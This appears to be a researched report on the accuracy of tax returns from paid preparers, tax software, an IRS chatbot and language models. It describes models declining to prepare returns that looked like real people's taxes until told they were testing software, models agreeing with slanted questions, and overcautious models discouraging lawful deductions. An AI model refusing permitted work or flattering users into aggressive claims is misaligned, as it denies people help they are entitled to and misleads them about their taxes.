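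GAO controlled for other influences in one comparison between preparers. Using audit data for 2001, it found that the odds of a paid preparer's return being accurate were 72 percent higher in Oregon, which requires training and an exam, than for comparable returns in the rest of the country. In California, which requires training but no exam, returns were less accurate than elsewhere. GAO said the Oregon result was consistent with regulation improving accuracy but did not prove it. Since nearly all preparers used computers by then, the results suggest that accuracy depended on something besides having the software.

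### The same customer at nineteen offices

Another way to avoid selection effects is to send every preparer the same customer, which GAO did twice. In 2006, its staff had returns prepared at 19 outlets of several tax preparation chains and found mistakes at all 19, including unwarranted refunds of up to $2,000. In 2014, its investigators visited 19 randomly chosen chain offices in one metropolitan area, in a state that doesn't regulate preparers. GAO had worked out the correct returns beforehand, with advice from congressional tax staff, and coached the investigators to answer questions consistently.

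Ten of the 2014 visits used the case of a waitress with cash tips and two children, one of whom lived elsewhere. Nine used the case of a married mechanic with income from side jobs. Only 2 of the 19 preparers arrived at the correct refund. Four more were within $52 of it, and the other 13 overstated the refund by $100 or more. The waitress should have received $3,804, and some preparers promised her as much as $7,522.

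Four of the waitress's returns overstated her refund by exactly $654 because the preparers left out her cash tips. Three overstated it by exactly $3,718 because the preparers left out the tips and also claimed the child who lived elsewhere. Identical wrong totals are what one would expect from programs that calculate correctly on the same wrong entries. Leaving out the mechanic's side income similarly made his income appear low enough for the earned income credit, so a single omission also produced a credit he was not entitled to.

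The preparers did well on questions that software could settle. Eighteen of the 19 chose correctly between the standard deduction and itemizing. But 12 of the 19 left out income that had no W-2, even though the investigators had mentioned it. One told the waitress that she did not need to report tips missing from her W-2, and two calculated the mechanic's refund with and without the side-job income, then left that income out. Another preparer asked how long the waitress's older child lived with her and learned that it was only on weekends. After consulting the office manager, this preparer wrongly told her she could claim the child if nobody else did.

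The samples were small and came from chain offices, and GAO said the results can't be generalized to the whole industry. It did not visit accountants, lawyers or independent preparers, or have anyone enter the waitress's facts in a consumer program, so the visits don't show whether she would have done better by herself. They do allow a comparison of the two kinds of error on the same returns, where the arithmetic was mostly right and the facts were mostly wrong. GAO's method would also be a good way to test whether a language model includes the tips.

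### Credits paid in error and credits missed

Processing errors are much more common on paper returns, but overpaid credits are not. In *Tax Preparers, Refund Anticipation Products, and EITC Noncompliance*, Jones (2017) linked a Census household survey to IRS records for tax years 2008 to 2014. The survey shows who lives with whom, and the tax records show income and what the IRS paid, so Jones could estimate which families received an earned income credit they were not entitled to. Incorrect payments were most likely and largest among people who used a preparer, followed by people who filed online themselves and then people who filed on paper.

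Software might have caused some of this. A program prompts users about the credit whenever the income and children they enter make it possible, so it may lead to claims that people filling out a paper form would not have made, and some of those will be wrong. But people who expect a large credit have more reason to seek out software or a preparer, and some of the errors may be deliberate. Some of the "paper" returns must also have been prepared with software. Jones used survey answers rather than audits, so if the survey recorded the wrong home for a child, a correct payment would look like an overpayment. That could happen more often in the complicated families who turn to preparers.

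Jones had better evidence about preparers themselves because their business changed suddenly. Many had sold refund anticipation loans, which advanced a customer's refund at high interest. In 2010 the IRS stopped telling preparers whether a customer had debts that would be deducted from the refund, and most lenders stopped offering the loans. Preparers replaced the loans with temporary bank accounts that received the refund and paid the preparer's fee out of it. Preparers could add charges to these accounts, and the charges tended to rise with the number of credits claimed and the size of the refund.

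Jones found that incorrect payments then became more frequent and larger among people who used a preparer and bought one of these products. Jones attributes the increase to preparers because their reasons to overclaim had changed that year, while the customers' had not obviously changed. If that is right, selection explains only part of the difference between preparers and other methods.

Preparers also missed deductions that taxpayers were entitled to. In GAO's 2014 visits, two of the ten preparers who saw the waitress left out her deduction for student loan interest. One of the nine who saw the mechanic gave him the standard deduction when itemizing would have deducted about $3,000 more. Seven claimed his sales tax, but five of those claimed too little. The IRS has an online calculator that estimates the amount from a ZIP code and an income, so a computer should catch that sort of mistake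 easily. Only one of the 19 refunds was too small overall, by $52, because omitted income usually outweighed missed deductions.

Software should also reduce missed credits among people who use it, since it can calculate the earned income credit for someone who has never heard of it. Early figures on electronic filing are weak evidence for this. According to GAO, electronic filers in 1991 were more likely than other taxpayers to claim the credit, and their average refund was $1,200, compared with $930 for taxpayers in general. But they had lower incomes, and people who already expected a credit had the most reason to file electronically, since its main attraction was a fast refund. Software also can't offer the credit to someone who never starts a return.

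## How the design of software changes what people report

A return can be wrong even when the taxpayer told the truth, as when preparers left out the cash tips that GAO's undercover waitress had mentioned. Compliance, in the narrow sense, means reporting what one knows to be true, while accuracy means that the return states the right tax. The worker who thinks that cash repair jobs don't count is compliant but files an inaccurate return, and one who knows they count and still answers no is neither compliant nor accurate.

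Official statistics mostly count lies and mistakes together, because an auditor can see that $3,000 is missing without knowing why. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to fraud, and the width of that range suggests how hard it is to tell the two apart.

Clearer questions can help honest people file accurate returns. But the software's design may also affect how honestly people choose to report, and several researchers have tested this in experiments.

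### Where there is room to misreport

The tax gap is the tax that people and businesses owe but don't pay on time. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), the gap was $696 billion, of which the agency expected to eventually receive about $90 billion. The largest part, $381 billion, comes from individuals who filed on time but understated their income tax.

| What people misreported | Does anyone else report it to the IRS? | Tax lost, 2022 | Share of the $381 billion |
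|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and tips | Yes, and employers withhold tax | $9 billion | 2% |
| Interest, dividends, pensions, Social Security | Yes | $22 billion | 6% |
| Partnership income, capital gains | In part | $71 billion | 19% |
| Sole proprietors' profits, rents, farm and other income | Little or not at all | $179 billion | 47% |
| Tax credits | Varies | $48 billion | 12% |
| Deductions, filing status and the rest | Varies | $53 billion | 14% |

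Sole proprietors, people who run an unincorporated business of their own, account for $117 billion of the $179 billion. The IRS estimates from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns that people misreported 1 percent of wages and 6 percent of income like interest and pensions. By the same estimate, they left out about 55 percent of the income that almost nobody else reports to the IRS. That figure includes a statistical allowance for income the auditors failed to find.

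This limits how much any program can change what people report. If Nina types $22,000 in wages instead of $32,000, the IRS's computers will detect the error. The design of the screen matters more for what she reports about her mileage and where her son slept.

We can't tell from the 2022 figures whether software has made people more or less honest, because the IRS projected them by assuming that people still behaved as they did in 2014 to 2016. The share of tax that people pay voluntarily and on time has stayed at about 85 percent largely for that reason. The IRS (2024) calculates that one more percentage point would bring in about $46 billion, so even a small effect of software would be worth knowing about. The agency planned to publish an estimate for 2023 in the fall of 2025, but it hadn't appeared by September 2026 (Bell, 2026, *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*) or by mid-November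 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*).

### The refund counter

The major home tax programs show a running total of the user's refund or tax due at the top of the screen and update it with every entry. After Nina had entered her wages and her son, the total would show a refund of about $4,300, plus whatever her employer withheld. Entering the $9,000 from deliveries would cut that by about $3,300, and entering her 5,000 delivery miles would add back about $1,300. She would also reach $2,300 on a paper form, but the form wouldn't show her how much each answer changed her refund as she gave it.

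William Brink and Lorraine Lee tested the effect of the counter in 2015. As Brink (2016) describes in *The Social Science of Tax Preparation Software*, they randomly assigned people to complete a hypothetical return on which they either owed money or were due a refund. The return included some cash income whose true amount was uncertain, and participants decided how much of it to report. Those who owed tax reported over 25 percent less cash income than those due a refund. When Brink and Lee removed the counter, the difference became much smaller.

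Brink explains this with prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people tend to take risks to avoid a loss but play safe with a gain. Someone who sees a $500 bill may prefer a small chance of a much larger bill to paying $500 for certain, while someone who sees a $500 refund has less reason to risk it.

The participants weren't necessarily lying. A person who took in between $2,000 and $3,000 in cash can report the lower figure with a fairly clear conscience, and may be more likely to do so after watching the counter change to show tax owed. An experiment with a known amount would have tested honesty more cleanly, but real cash income is often uncertain because many people keep poor records.

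If the counter affects what people report, so does the order of the questions. Brink gives the example of the penalty for lacking health insurance, which taxpayers first had to deal with in 2015. Many programs assumed that the user had no insurance and subtracted the penalty until the user said otherwise, but they asked about insurance only after all the income and deductions. An insured person could see a refund that was too low, or a bill they didn't owe, throughout the interview. Going by the experiment, some of them would have reported less income as a result, although Brink and Lee did not test this.

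### Who made the program

A later pair of experiments compared commercial software with software made by a tax authority. People who owed tax, the more aggressive group in earlier research, reported less aggressively in the authority's program, and the gap between them and people due a refund narrowed. Putting the authority's logo on a commercial program did not have the same effect. Participants thought they were more likely to be caught if they used the authority's own program, and this accounted for some of the difference.

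The finished return goes to the same agency whichever program produces it, so this part of the effect comes from what people believe about detection. This effect may also be hard to use in practice. The taxpayers Reed and colleagues studied rated IRS software lowest. If people who would rather not report their cash income are especially wary of a government program, they will choose another one, and the honesty of those who remain will be weak evidence about the design.

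### Reminders to be honest

Taxpayers declare under penalty of perjury that their return is true, but only at the end, after they have made every decision. A laboratory study published in 2012 suggested that people report more honestly if they sign at the beginning, and Brink recommended the idea to software companies. California's tax agency tried it on real returns.

*2018 Tax Filing Season Honesty and Accuracy Nudge* (Kennedy, Linos and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of 11,557 Californians using one company's commercial tax software. The software assigned people to groups by the second at which they submitted an address, which is as good as random. Just under half saw a reminder that they were responsible for completing the return honestly and accurately, with a box they could tick. The rest saw the usual screen.

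The reminder had no detectable effect on income, deductions, credits or tax. A few filers had very high incomes, which made the averages unstable, so the researchers capped the largest values. They could then rule out the reminder raising the average state tax bill by $15 or more. They hadn't planned the cap in advance, but other ways of handling the outliers gave similar results.

One type of error did become rarer among people who saw the reminder. California checks the withholding that filers claim against what employers report, and mismatches fell by 0.38 percentage points, or 44 percent. But fewer than 1 percent of filers made this error, and the researchers tested so many outcomes that one or two would probably have changed by chance. Adjustments that lower a person's tax also rose, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

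The message was also easy to ignore because nobody had to tick the box, and less than half of 1 percent of those who saw it clicked for an explanation. However, a replication published after the trial began also found that early honesty messages didn't work, and the journal retracted the 2012 study in 2021 after outside researchers reported evidence of fabricated data. There is now very little evidence to support moving the declaration to the start.

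### Figures already on the form

Several countries send taxpayers a return prefilled with the figures the tax agency already holds. This saves work and should prevent copying errors, but it also shows taxpayers what the agency doesn't know.

Fonseca and Grimshaw (2015), in *Does using behavioural prompts in pre-populated tax forms affect compliance?*, tested this online with 559 British taxpayers. Each participant received the profile of an invented taxpayer, filed a return for that person, and kept the income left after tax and any fines. Participants earned about £30 on average. The profile listed self-employment income of 52,300 in experimental currency, made up of two amounts. Some participants entered this income on the return themselves. Others found a figure already filled in, which could be correct, too low because it left out one of the amounts, or too high because it counted one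 twice.

The correct figure did not significantly change the share of tax owed that people declared, although all but one participant accepted it. Compliance fell sharply when the figure was too low. About a third left it unchanged, just over half corrected it, and the rest raised it but not far enough. About 40 percent of those given a figure that was too high also left it unchanged and so overpaid, which suggests that some people accept whatever is on the form. Others evidently took advantage of the low figure, because more participants in the groups given one said afterward that they had chosen to evade. The experiment can't completely separate the two motives.

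Fonseca and Grimshaw then tried to counter the effect of the low pre-filled figure. Requiring people to tick a box before editing it made things worse, and almost half now left it unchanged. A message saying that most people in their position entered more than 40,000, and that lower figures were more likely to lead to an audit, had virtually no effect when everyone saw it from the start. When the same message appeared only in response to a figure below 40,000, the share who declared the correct income rose by 20 percentage points.

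That contrast may help explain the Californian result, since the honesty reminder also appeared regardless of what the filer had done. Commercial programs already warn users when a deduction they enter looks unusual for someone in their situation. Brink reports that these warnings made people, mainly novices, much more conservative in experiments. But a company that sets the threshold for warnings too low will scare people out of deductions they are entitled to.

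### From the laboratory to filing season

Most of this evidence comes from people filing returns made up for experiments. A participant in the British experiment could gain at most £13.56 by cheating. Cheating raised expected earnings, because the chance of an audit was never above 10 percent and anyone caught paid only the missing tax plus a fine of half that amount. Even so, people who started with a blank form declared close to 90 percent of the tax they owed. They could also claim an expense based on a die roll that nobody could check, and they did not report more high rolls than a fair die would give.

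By contrast, the IRS estimates that Americans leave out more than half of the income that nobody else reports to the agency. The two figures come from different countries and measure different things, but the gap suggests that the experiments are a poor guide to how much people cheat. People who volunteer for a paid study may be unusually honest, or may not think a few pounds is worth lying for. Hypothetical returns could also overstate cheating, because underreporting on them carries no real penalty. The experiments are more useful for showing whether a design leads people to cheat more or less.

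There is a little evidence on prefilled returns from real filing seasons. Fonseca and Grimshaw describe research by Kotakorpi and Laamanen on Finland in the mid-1990s, when only some taxpayers received partly prefilled forms. Those taxpayers became less likely to report items that were not already on the form, whether income or deductions. Kotakorpi and Laamanen mainly attribute this to the simpler form, which people could accept without doing any more work, because someone who was only trying to evade tax would have kept claiming the deductions. This suggests that a form's design can reduce what people report without making them less honest.

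The Californian trial measured real returns, but it may have missed effects on a minority of filers. Most filers live mainly on wages, which are hard to misreport. If the reminder had led one filer in ten, such as those with cash income, to pay $100 more, the average would have risen by only $10, which the trial could not have ruled out. A better trial would recruit sole proprietors and vary the refund counter. Companies could run one at little cost, since they already decide what each user sees.

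### When the program gives an opinion

A refund counter can influence people without telling them anything about the law, whereas a chatbot can tell a user that a doubtful deduction is allowed. In *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, Swider tested how people respond to such advice by showing them written advice that he labeled as coming from either an "AI chatbot" or a certified public accountant. The participants did not talk to a real language model, and the chatbot in the scenario had no search tool.

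The 302 participants, all with some experience of or interest in running a business, read about Alex, a self-employed web developer who eats lunch in a café during video calls with clients. Alex is preparing a return with tax software and wonders whether the lunches are deductible. The adviser explains that the law doesn't address clients who are present only by video, then says either that the meals are deductible or that they are not. A fifth group saw no advice. Participants predicted whether Alex would take the deduction and rated how sure they were. Swider combined these answers into a score from -10 (certain Alex would not) to 10 (certain Alex would). He asked about Alex because people may not admit what they would do themselves.

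| Advice Alex received | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| Chatbot says the meals are deductible | 6.6 |
| Accountant says the meals are deductible | 8.0 |
| Chatbot says the meals are not deductible | -1.8 |
| Accountant says the meals are not deductible | -2.0 |

Aggressive advice from a chatbot made the predicted claims more aggressive, and cautious advice made them less so. The cautious advice moved the score further, but participants already leaned toward the deduction, which left less room for the score to rise. The aggressive advice moved the score about 44 percent of the way to the top of the scale, and the cautious advice moved it about 41 percent of the way to the bottom.

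In this research, "aggressive" means choosing the reading that lowers the tax where the law is unclear. That isn't dishonest, and Alex's deduction may well be legal, since the regulations don't clearly require a client to be in the room. Participants may also have leaned toward claiming it partly because Swider told all of them that the IRS audits fewer than 1 percent of taxpayers.

When Swider asked participants directly how likely Alex was to rely on the advice, they rated the likelihood 8.3 out of 10 if the advice was to deduct and 6.1 if it was not to deduct. They expected Alex to rely somewhat less on the chatbot than on the accountant, because they thought the accountant knew more and was more committed to lowering Alex's tax.

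### What this predicts for language models

A company that offers tax advice from a language model also decides how the advice sounds. Swider notes that ChatGPT usually added a caveat to tax answers and told users to consult a professional, while other chatbots answered confidently. He calls the caveat a development choice. The Californian and British results suggest that a caveat under every answer will do little. A reply to something the user has just typed should do more, such as asking someone who claims 15,000 business miles whether they kept a log.

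A model's tendency to agree with users is harder to control. Developers commonly train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement. If users rate a yes above a no, as Swider's results on reliance suggest they would, this training would favor aggressive advice even if no one intended it. The wording of a question could then affect the tax return. Someone who asks "My lunches are deductible, right?" would get a yes more often than someone who describes the same lunches and asks how the law treats them. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same facts twice, with the question slanted toward yes and then toward no, and comparing the answers. Swider leaves open whether AI advice is more aggressive than a professional's.

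Any such effect should show up mainly on the lines that depend on the taxpayer's word. An agreeable model can change little on the return of a nurse with one W-2, but it could change a good deal on the return of a sole proprietor with cash customers and a car used for both work and family. A model trained to be very cautious could also cost some people money by discouraging them from claiming deductions that the law allows.

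## How mistakes spread: people, software and language models

An error rate measures how many returns are wrong, but not how the mistakes are related. If a preparer in Ohio copies a figure wrongly, the mistake doesn't affect another preparer's customers in Texas. But if a programmer at Intuit types the wrong income limit for a credit, every TurboTax user near that limit may file a wrong return. With a language model, most web developers who ask whether their café lunches are deductible might get a yes, while others with the same habits get a "probably not."

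Scattered mistakes are those that preparers make separately. A shared fault is a defect in a common tool that causes the same mistake for many users. A language model can be expected to give variable answers, which change from one run or wording to the next but are biased in the same direction for everyone.

### A million returns, one percent wrong

Suppose a million people file and each return has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. On average, 10,000 returns will be wrong under any of these patterns, because the average doesn't depend on whether mistakes happen together. But the number in a given year can be much further from that average under some patterns than others. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average.

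N is the number of returns, p is the chance of an error on each, and r is the correlation between the errors on any two. The correlation is 0 when a mistake on one return doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, and 1 when all the returns are right or wrong together. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of wrong returns is N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]. The part before the bracket is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 9,900.

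| Correlation between errors | Average number wrong | Standard deviation | A typical run of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10,000 | about 100 | Nearly always between 9,800 and 10,200 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 9,950 | Often none, often 10,000, sometimes 30,000 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 10,000 | about 99,500 | None in 99 years, all million in the hundredth |

A correlation of 0.01, which would look negligible in most surveys, makes the standard deviation a hundred times larger here because it applies to about 500 billion pairs of returns.

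An ordinary program could easily produce a correlation of that size. Suppose the million filers fall into 100 groups of 10,000, such as farmers with a loss or widows with a young child, and each group's returns depend on its own line of code, which has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Two filers picked at random are in the same group about one time in 100, and then their returns are right or wrong together, so the correlation averages about 0.01. In 37 years out of 100, every line is correct. In another 37, one group's 10,000 returns are all wrong, and in the remaining 26, at least two groups' returns are all wrong.

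Suppose instead that a company prepares returns with a language model and replaces the model every year. Half the versions make no mistakes, and the other half make mistakes on a random 2 percent of returns. The correlation is again about 0.01, but the 20,000 wrong returns in a bad year have no form or income level in common that an investigator could search for.

Human preparers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. Several preparers who saw an undercover GAO investigator posing as a waitress reached the same wrong refund by leaving out the same tips. Preparers learn from the same manuals, use the same programs and like to please customers. Their errors are therefore correlated, but nobody appears to have measured how strongly.

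Mistakes affect tax revenue much more when they all go in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 returns are each wrong by $500. If each is randomly too high or too low, the errors mostly cancel, and the Treasury typically ends up about $50,000 ahead or behind. If they all understate the tax, it loses $5 million.

A software fault shared by many users can do the most damage at once, but it is also the easiest to correct. Identical mistakes attract attention, one change to the code stops them, and the company can look up who used the faulty version. Ten thousand scattered mistakes might take ten thousand audits to find. When a language model's answers vary, a tendency toward one mistake can still harm many people at once, and an investigator who repeats the question may get a correct answer.

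### Faults in tax programs

The simplest shared failure is an outage. On the filing deadline in 2007, some of Intuit's customers could not reliably e-file for about 13 hours. The outage affected some 171,000 returns, according to GAO's *Many Taxpayers Rely on Tax Software* (2009). The IRS extended the deadline for these people and charged no late-filing penalties. Intuit refunded their e-filing fees and agreed to pay any other penalties. The outage did not make anyone's tax wrong, and customers could see that something had failed.

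Other countries had larger failures in the same period. In March 2007 the Canadian tax agency could not process any paper or electronic returns for nine days, and in January 2008 a failure of Britain's online service led the government to give filers an extra 24 hours. American industry representatives told GAO that a market with several companies protects against such failures because customers can switch. That protection was limited, since three companies then e-filed 88 percent of the returns that individuals prepared for themselves.

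A fault in February 2013 did less visible harm to more people. Form 8863, which students and parents use to claim education credits, includes a series of yes-or-no questions. When customers answered no to some of them, H&R Block's software filled in the form correctly but sent the IRS a blank, according to the Star Tribune's *Glitch in tax filing software delays 660,000 refunds*. The IRS delayed the 660,000 refunds by up to six weeks. *Software glitch delays 660,000 tax refunds* (Ohlemacher, 2013) reported that the people affected were about 10 percent of those the agency expected to claim the credits that year, and that a few other companies had similar problems.

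About 600,000 of the 660,000 were H&R Block customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H&R Block error causing lengthy tax refund delays for customers* (2013). One was an unemployed student who had been counting on the money for rent. The customers had given correct answers, and the company said it had prepared their returns accurately. Because every faulty return included the same form and came in between February 14 and 22, the IRS could identify them all.

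Minnesota's trouble that spring involved many small faults. On March 8, the Minnesota Department of Revenue advised people not to file Minnesota returns with any Intuit product (*Important Notice for Taxpayers Using Intuit Products*, 2013). Three days later, the department listed 13 faults that affected about 14,000 taxpayers (Minnesota Department of Revenue, 2013).

In six of the 13 cases, the program had the right figure or choice but sent the state something else. For example, it sent a negative federal income as a positive one. In the other seven, it put wrong amounts on returns. Lacerte, one of Intuit's programs for professionals, gave too large a property tax refund to some homeowners with incomes over $16,000 and property tax over $3,500. TurboTax and ProSeries, another professional program, miscalculated a credit for married couples in which the lower earner made at least $88,000.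 A couple who paid an accountant to check their TurboTax return could have received the same wrong credit if the accountant used ProSeries.

For several of the faults, Intuit gave Minnesota a list of returns and the state corrected them itself. Couples who had already filed with the wrong marriage credit had to amend their returns. On March 19, the Minnesota Department of Revenue announced that people could keep using Intuit's products (*Intuit software issues have been fixed*, 2013).

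In 2024 a fault in TurboTax led it to recommend Oregon's standard deduction to more than 12,000 filers who would have paid less by itemizing their deductions, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *TurboTax Promises Refunds to Oregon Filers Whose Returns It Bungled*. The fault did not stop their returns from going through. State officials told Intuit in early April that they suspected a problem. Intuit first replied that it could not reproduce the problem, and acknowledged it only after more inquiries from the state and The Oregonian, a newspaper.

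Software normally compares the two deductions well, so users have little reason to check its choice. *Wyden Demands Intuit Help Oregonians* (2024), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, made this point and added that TurboTax's guarantee of the largest refund encouraged people to trust the choice. *TurboTax error shrinks refunds for some Oregon income tax filers* (2024), in the Bend Bulletin, describes one filer who did check. Chuck Bradford compared his return with the previous year's, noticed fewer deductions, and found that a box he had not ticked was selected, asking for the standard deduction even if the alternative was better.

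Charlie Freret, a retired government lawyer, caught another TurboTax fault because he had already done his return on paper. The program had counted his medical insurance premiums twice and claimed a refund $600 too large. Intuit told reporters that the problem was apparently limited to retired federal workers and their survivors, according to the ABA Journal's *TurboTax Revises Software After Retired Lawyer Spots a Glitch*. This fits the group pattern in the arithmetic above, where one faulty line of code affects everyone with a particular form.

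The 2013 refund delay affected fewer than 1 in 200 individual returns, and the Oregon and Minnesota faults affected far fewer. In GAO's audit estimates, more than half of all returns were wrong, so shared faults look like a small source of mistakes compared with facts that people leave out or misunderstand. But the record includes only faults that someone noticed. The fields that H&R Block's software left blank held up returns at the IRS, so the agency was bound to notice. A fault that overcharges people without holding up their returns stays hidden until one of them checks the result against something else, and few people now also work out their taxes by hand.

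### Testing without an answer key

Companies look for faults before they reach customers. Industry officials told GAO that they spent tens of millions of dollars a year on testing and employed hundreds of tax analysts. But testers need right answers to check against, and there is no official list of them. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) note in *TaxCalcBench* that the IRS publishes its rules only in English, that each company must turn them into code, and that companies have built only about a dozen calculation engines. A tester can pay an expert to work out some returns by hand, but not the millions of combinations found in real returns.

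*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022), by Saeid Tizpaz-Niari and co-authors, describes a way to find faults without knowing the correct tax on any return. A tester compares two returns whose results should be related in a known way. For example, two people might have identical finances, but one of them is blind. The law gives the blind person a larger standard deduction, so that person should never owe more. If the program calculates a higher tax for the blind person, it has a fault.

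The researchers generated random returns and checked relations of this kind in an open-source tax program. They found unreliable results when the figure on the return was close to zero, and updated versions where programmers had left out an eligibility condition. The method misses any fault that shifts both returns equally. If a program used last year's standard deduction for everyone, the blind filer would still owe less than the sighted one, and the pair would pass the check.

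Another approach is to look for clusters of odd returns that came from the same program. The IRS would have struggled to do this in 2009, when GAO found that the identifying number on e-filed returns didn't show which package or version had produced them, and that returns printed from software and mailed had no such number. The IRS agreed to require one on printed returns. Advice from a chatbot would be even harder to trace, because if someone followed it and typed the result into TurboTax, the return would look like any other TurboTax return.

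### The IRS chatbot

TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit of one of the IRS's automated chat tools, shows how faults persist when nobody collects reports of them. The tool is a chatbot run by the office that deals with unpaid balances and missing returns. It gives preprogrammed answers on set topics and uses no generative AI, so the audit is not evidence about language models. Users can click through a menu or, in the English version, type words into a search box.

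TIGTA tested 206 paths through the chatbot's menu and found that the answers on 29 of them, or 14 percent, needed improvement. Some contained broken links, and others offered a form to download without explaining how to fill it in. When TIGTA typed in 53 terms instead, the chatbot failed to recognize 44 of them, or 83 percent, or answered them inadequately. "Debit Card" sent the user back to the opening menu, and some terms returned programming code. The auditors' list of terms isn't a sample of what taxpayers type, so the failure rate for taxpayers could be higher or lower.

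Each of these was a shared fault, affecting everyone who reached it. Such faults are easy to fix, and the IRS reported that it had corrected the links and answers after TIGTA pointed them out. But TIGTA ran its tests in March 2025, more than three years after the IRS launched the chatbot in December 2021. The chatbot asked users at the end of a session whether the information had helped and thanked them for their feedback, but IRS officials told the auditors that the agency neither collected nor reviewed the replies.

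A language model would recognize "debit card" in almost any phrasing, but an auditor could no longer read all the answers in advance. The IRS has no near-term plan to make the change. Officials told TIGTA that the agency's AI strategy was on hold indefinitely while the agency waited for the Treasury's strategy.

### Language models as calculators

*TaxCalcBench*, a mid-2025 paper by Bock and colleagues, tests whether a language model can replace the calculation engine entirely, using 51 invented federal returns for tax year 2024. The researchers work at Column Tax, which makes a calculation engine, and they drew the cases from their own tests of it. The returns are fairly simple, with wages, self-employment, investments and the common family credits. Each model received every fact it needed in an orderly list and had to produce the finished return. Some models declined to prepare what looked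 like a real person's taxes, so the researchers told them that they were helping to test software.

The main score counts a return as correct only if every checked line matches the expected amount to the dollar. The checked lines are among the most important on the main form. A more lenient score allows a difference of up to $5 on each line.

| Model, July 2025 | Returns correct (strict) | Returns correct (lenient) | Lines correct (strict) |
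|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 41% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 38% | 77% |

Much of the gap between strict and lenient scores comes from models calculating the tax from percentage rates instead of looking it up in the IRS table, as filers with taxable income below $100,000 must. The table gives one amount for each $50 band of income. For an unmarried head of household with taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 calculated $2,789. The table gives $2,792, which is the tax on $26,025, the middle of the band. The strict score counts this $3 error the same as a $3,000 one, so it makes the models look more dangerous than they were.

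Even under lenient scoring, about half or more of the returns were wrong. On one return with a health insurance subsidy, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong poverty level, invented line numbers and carried the error through to the final tax. Because later lines depend on earlier ones, a model could get 80% of lines right and still get two-thirds of returns wrong.

The models also gave different answers when run more than once on the same return. Bock and colleagues ran each model four times at each setting and counted how often all four runs were right. The share fell steadily as they required more runs to be right. A model with an independent 80 percent chance of getting a return right on each attempt would get all four right only 41 percent of the time.

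Asking a model the same question again helps only with errors that vary between runs. Suppose a model is wrong on one run in five at random, and a user takes the majority of three answers. The chance of a wrong result falls from 20 to about 10 percent. But if the model consistently uses percentages instead of the table, all three answers will be $2,789, and the user may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

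### Models that write the calculator

In October 2026, Han and colleagues tested much newer models on the same set of cases, with returns for tax year 2025. When GPT-6 worked out the returns directly, it got 38 percent strictly right and 54 percent within the $5 allowance. With web search, it got 66 percent strictly right. Part of that gain probably came from looking up new amounts, because Congress had changed several for 2025. Those changes may also explain why GPT-6 without search did only a little better than the best model of 2025 had done on the previous year's returns.

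The researchers then asked the models to write a program that would calculate the tax. The researchers first extracted every box from the IRS forms and gave each calculated box its own small function, which a language model wrote from the IRS instructions for that box. They ran the whole program on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free program written by people, for which they knew the correct amount in every box. When a box came out wrong, the model rewrote only that function, and they repeated this until every box matched. They then froze the program and ran it on the *TaxCalcBench* returns, which accountants had written separately and which were not used in the repairs.

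They compared this with two simpler methods. In one, the model writes the program in a single pass. In the other, it receives the results of running the program and revises the code freely, without help in locating the fault.

| Method, 2025 returns, strict score | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model works out the return | 38% | 40% | 40% | 6% |
| Same, with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% | not given |
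| Model writes a program once | 95% | 52.5% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Model revises the program freely | 100% | 95% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Model repairs it box by box | 100% | 85% | 72.5% | 85% |

Kimi K3 got 6 percent of returns right by itself and 95 percent with a program it had written and revised. The scores for models working alone appear to be fractions of 50 returns and the others fractions of 40, so the two sets of cases may differ, but gaps this large would remain even if they did.

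Researchers had tried related ideas a year earlier. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) compared models that calculated tax directly from the statutes with models paired with a logic program. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025), from Tizpaz-Niari's group, had models write tax software from the law and checked it by comparing its results on related returns.

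A program gives the same answer every time, so when a language model writes one, its mistakes recur on every return they apply to instead of varying between attempts. Han and colleagues found this with an older model, GPT-5.5. Its program for 2024 returns, repaired box by box, got 91 percent of boxes right but only 35 percent of returns, mainly because it miscalculated the refund line. That error made every return with a refund wrong but did not affect the others. Most real filers are due a refund, so any company would soon notice such an error, and could fix it by changing one function.

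Other faults would be harder to notice. The 51 returns ran nearly 99 percent of the boxes in the 2024 program but only 73 percent of its branches, the alternative paths that the code takes for different people. A program could therefore get every return right and still have errors in the other branches. Revising a program can also introduce errors. GPT-6 wrote a 2024 program in one pass that got every return right, but when it revised its program freely, it got only 86 percent right.

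To look beyond the test returns, the researchers picked 50 boxes at random and had an AI system try to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's code always gave the same result as the reference code. It proved this for 43 boxes and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. The model's code was wrong in six of those, and the reference code was wrong in the seventh, where it gave certain widowed taxpayers an amount of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the IRS instructions. The test returns would have exposed that error only if one of them described such a taxpayer. Comparing separately written programs can serve the same purpose as Freret's paper return, at least where the programs don't contain the same mistake.

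### Facts that the model has to ask for

*TaxCalcBench* gave the models every fact, as did Han and colleagues. If a model can write a reliable tax engine or use an existing one, the remaining mistakes will come mostly from collecting facts and deciding how the law applies to them, as they did with tax software.

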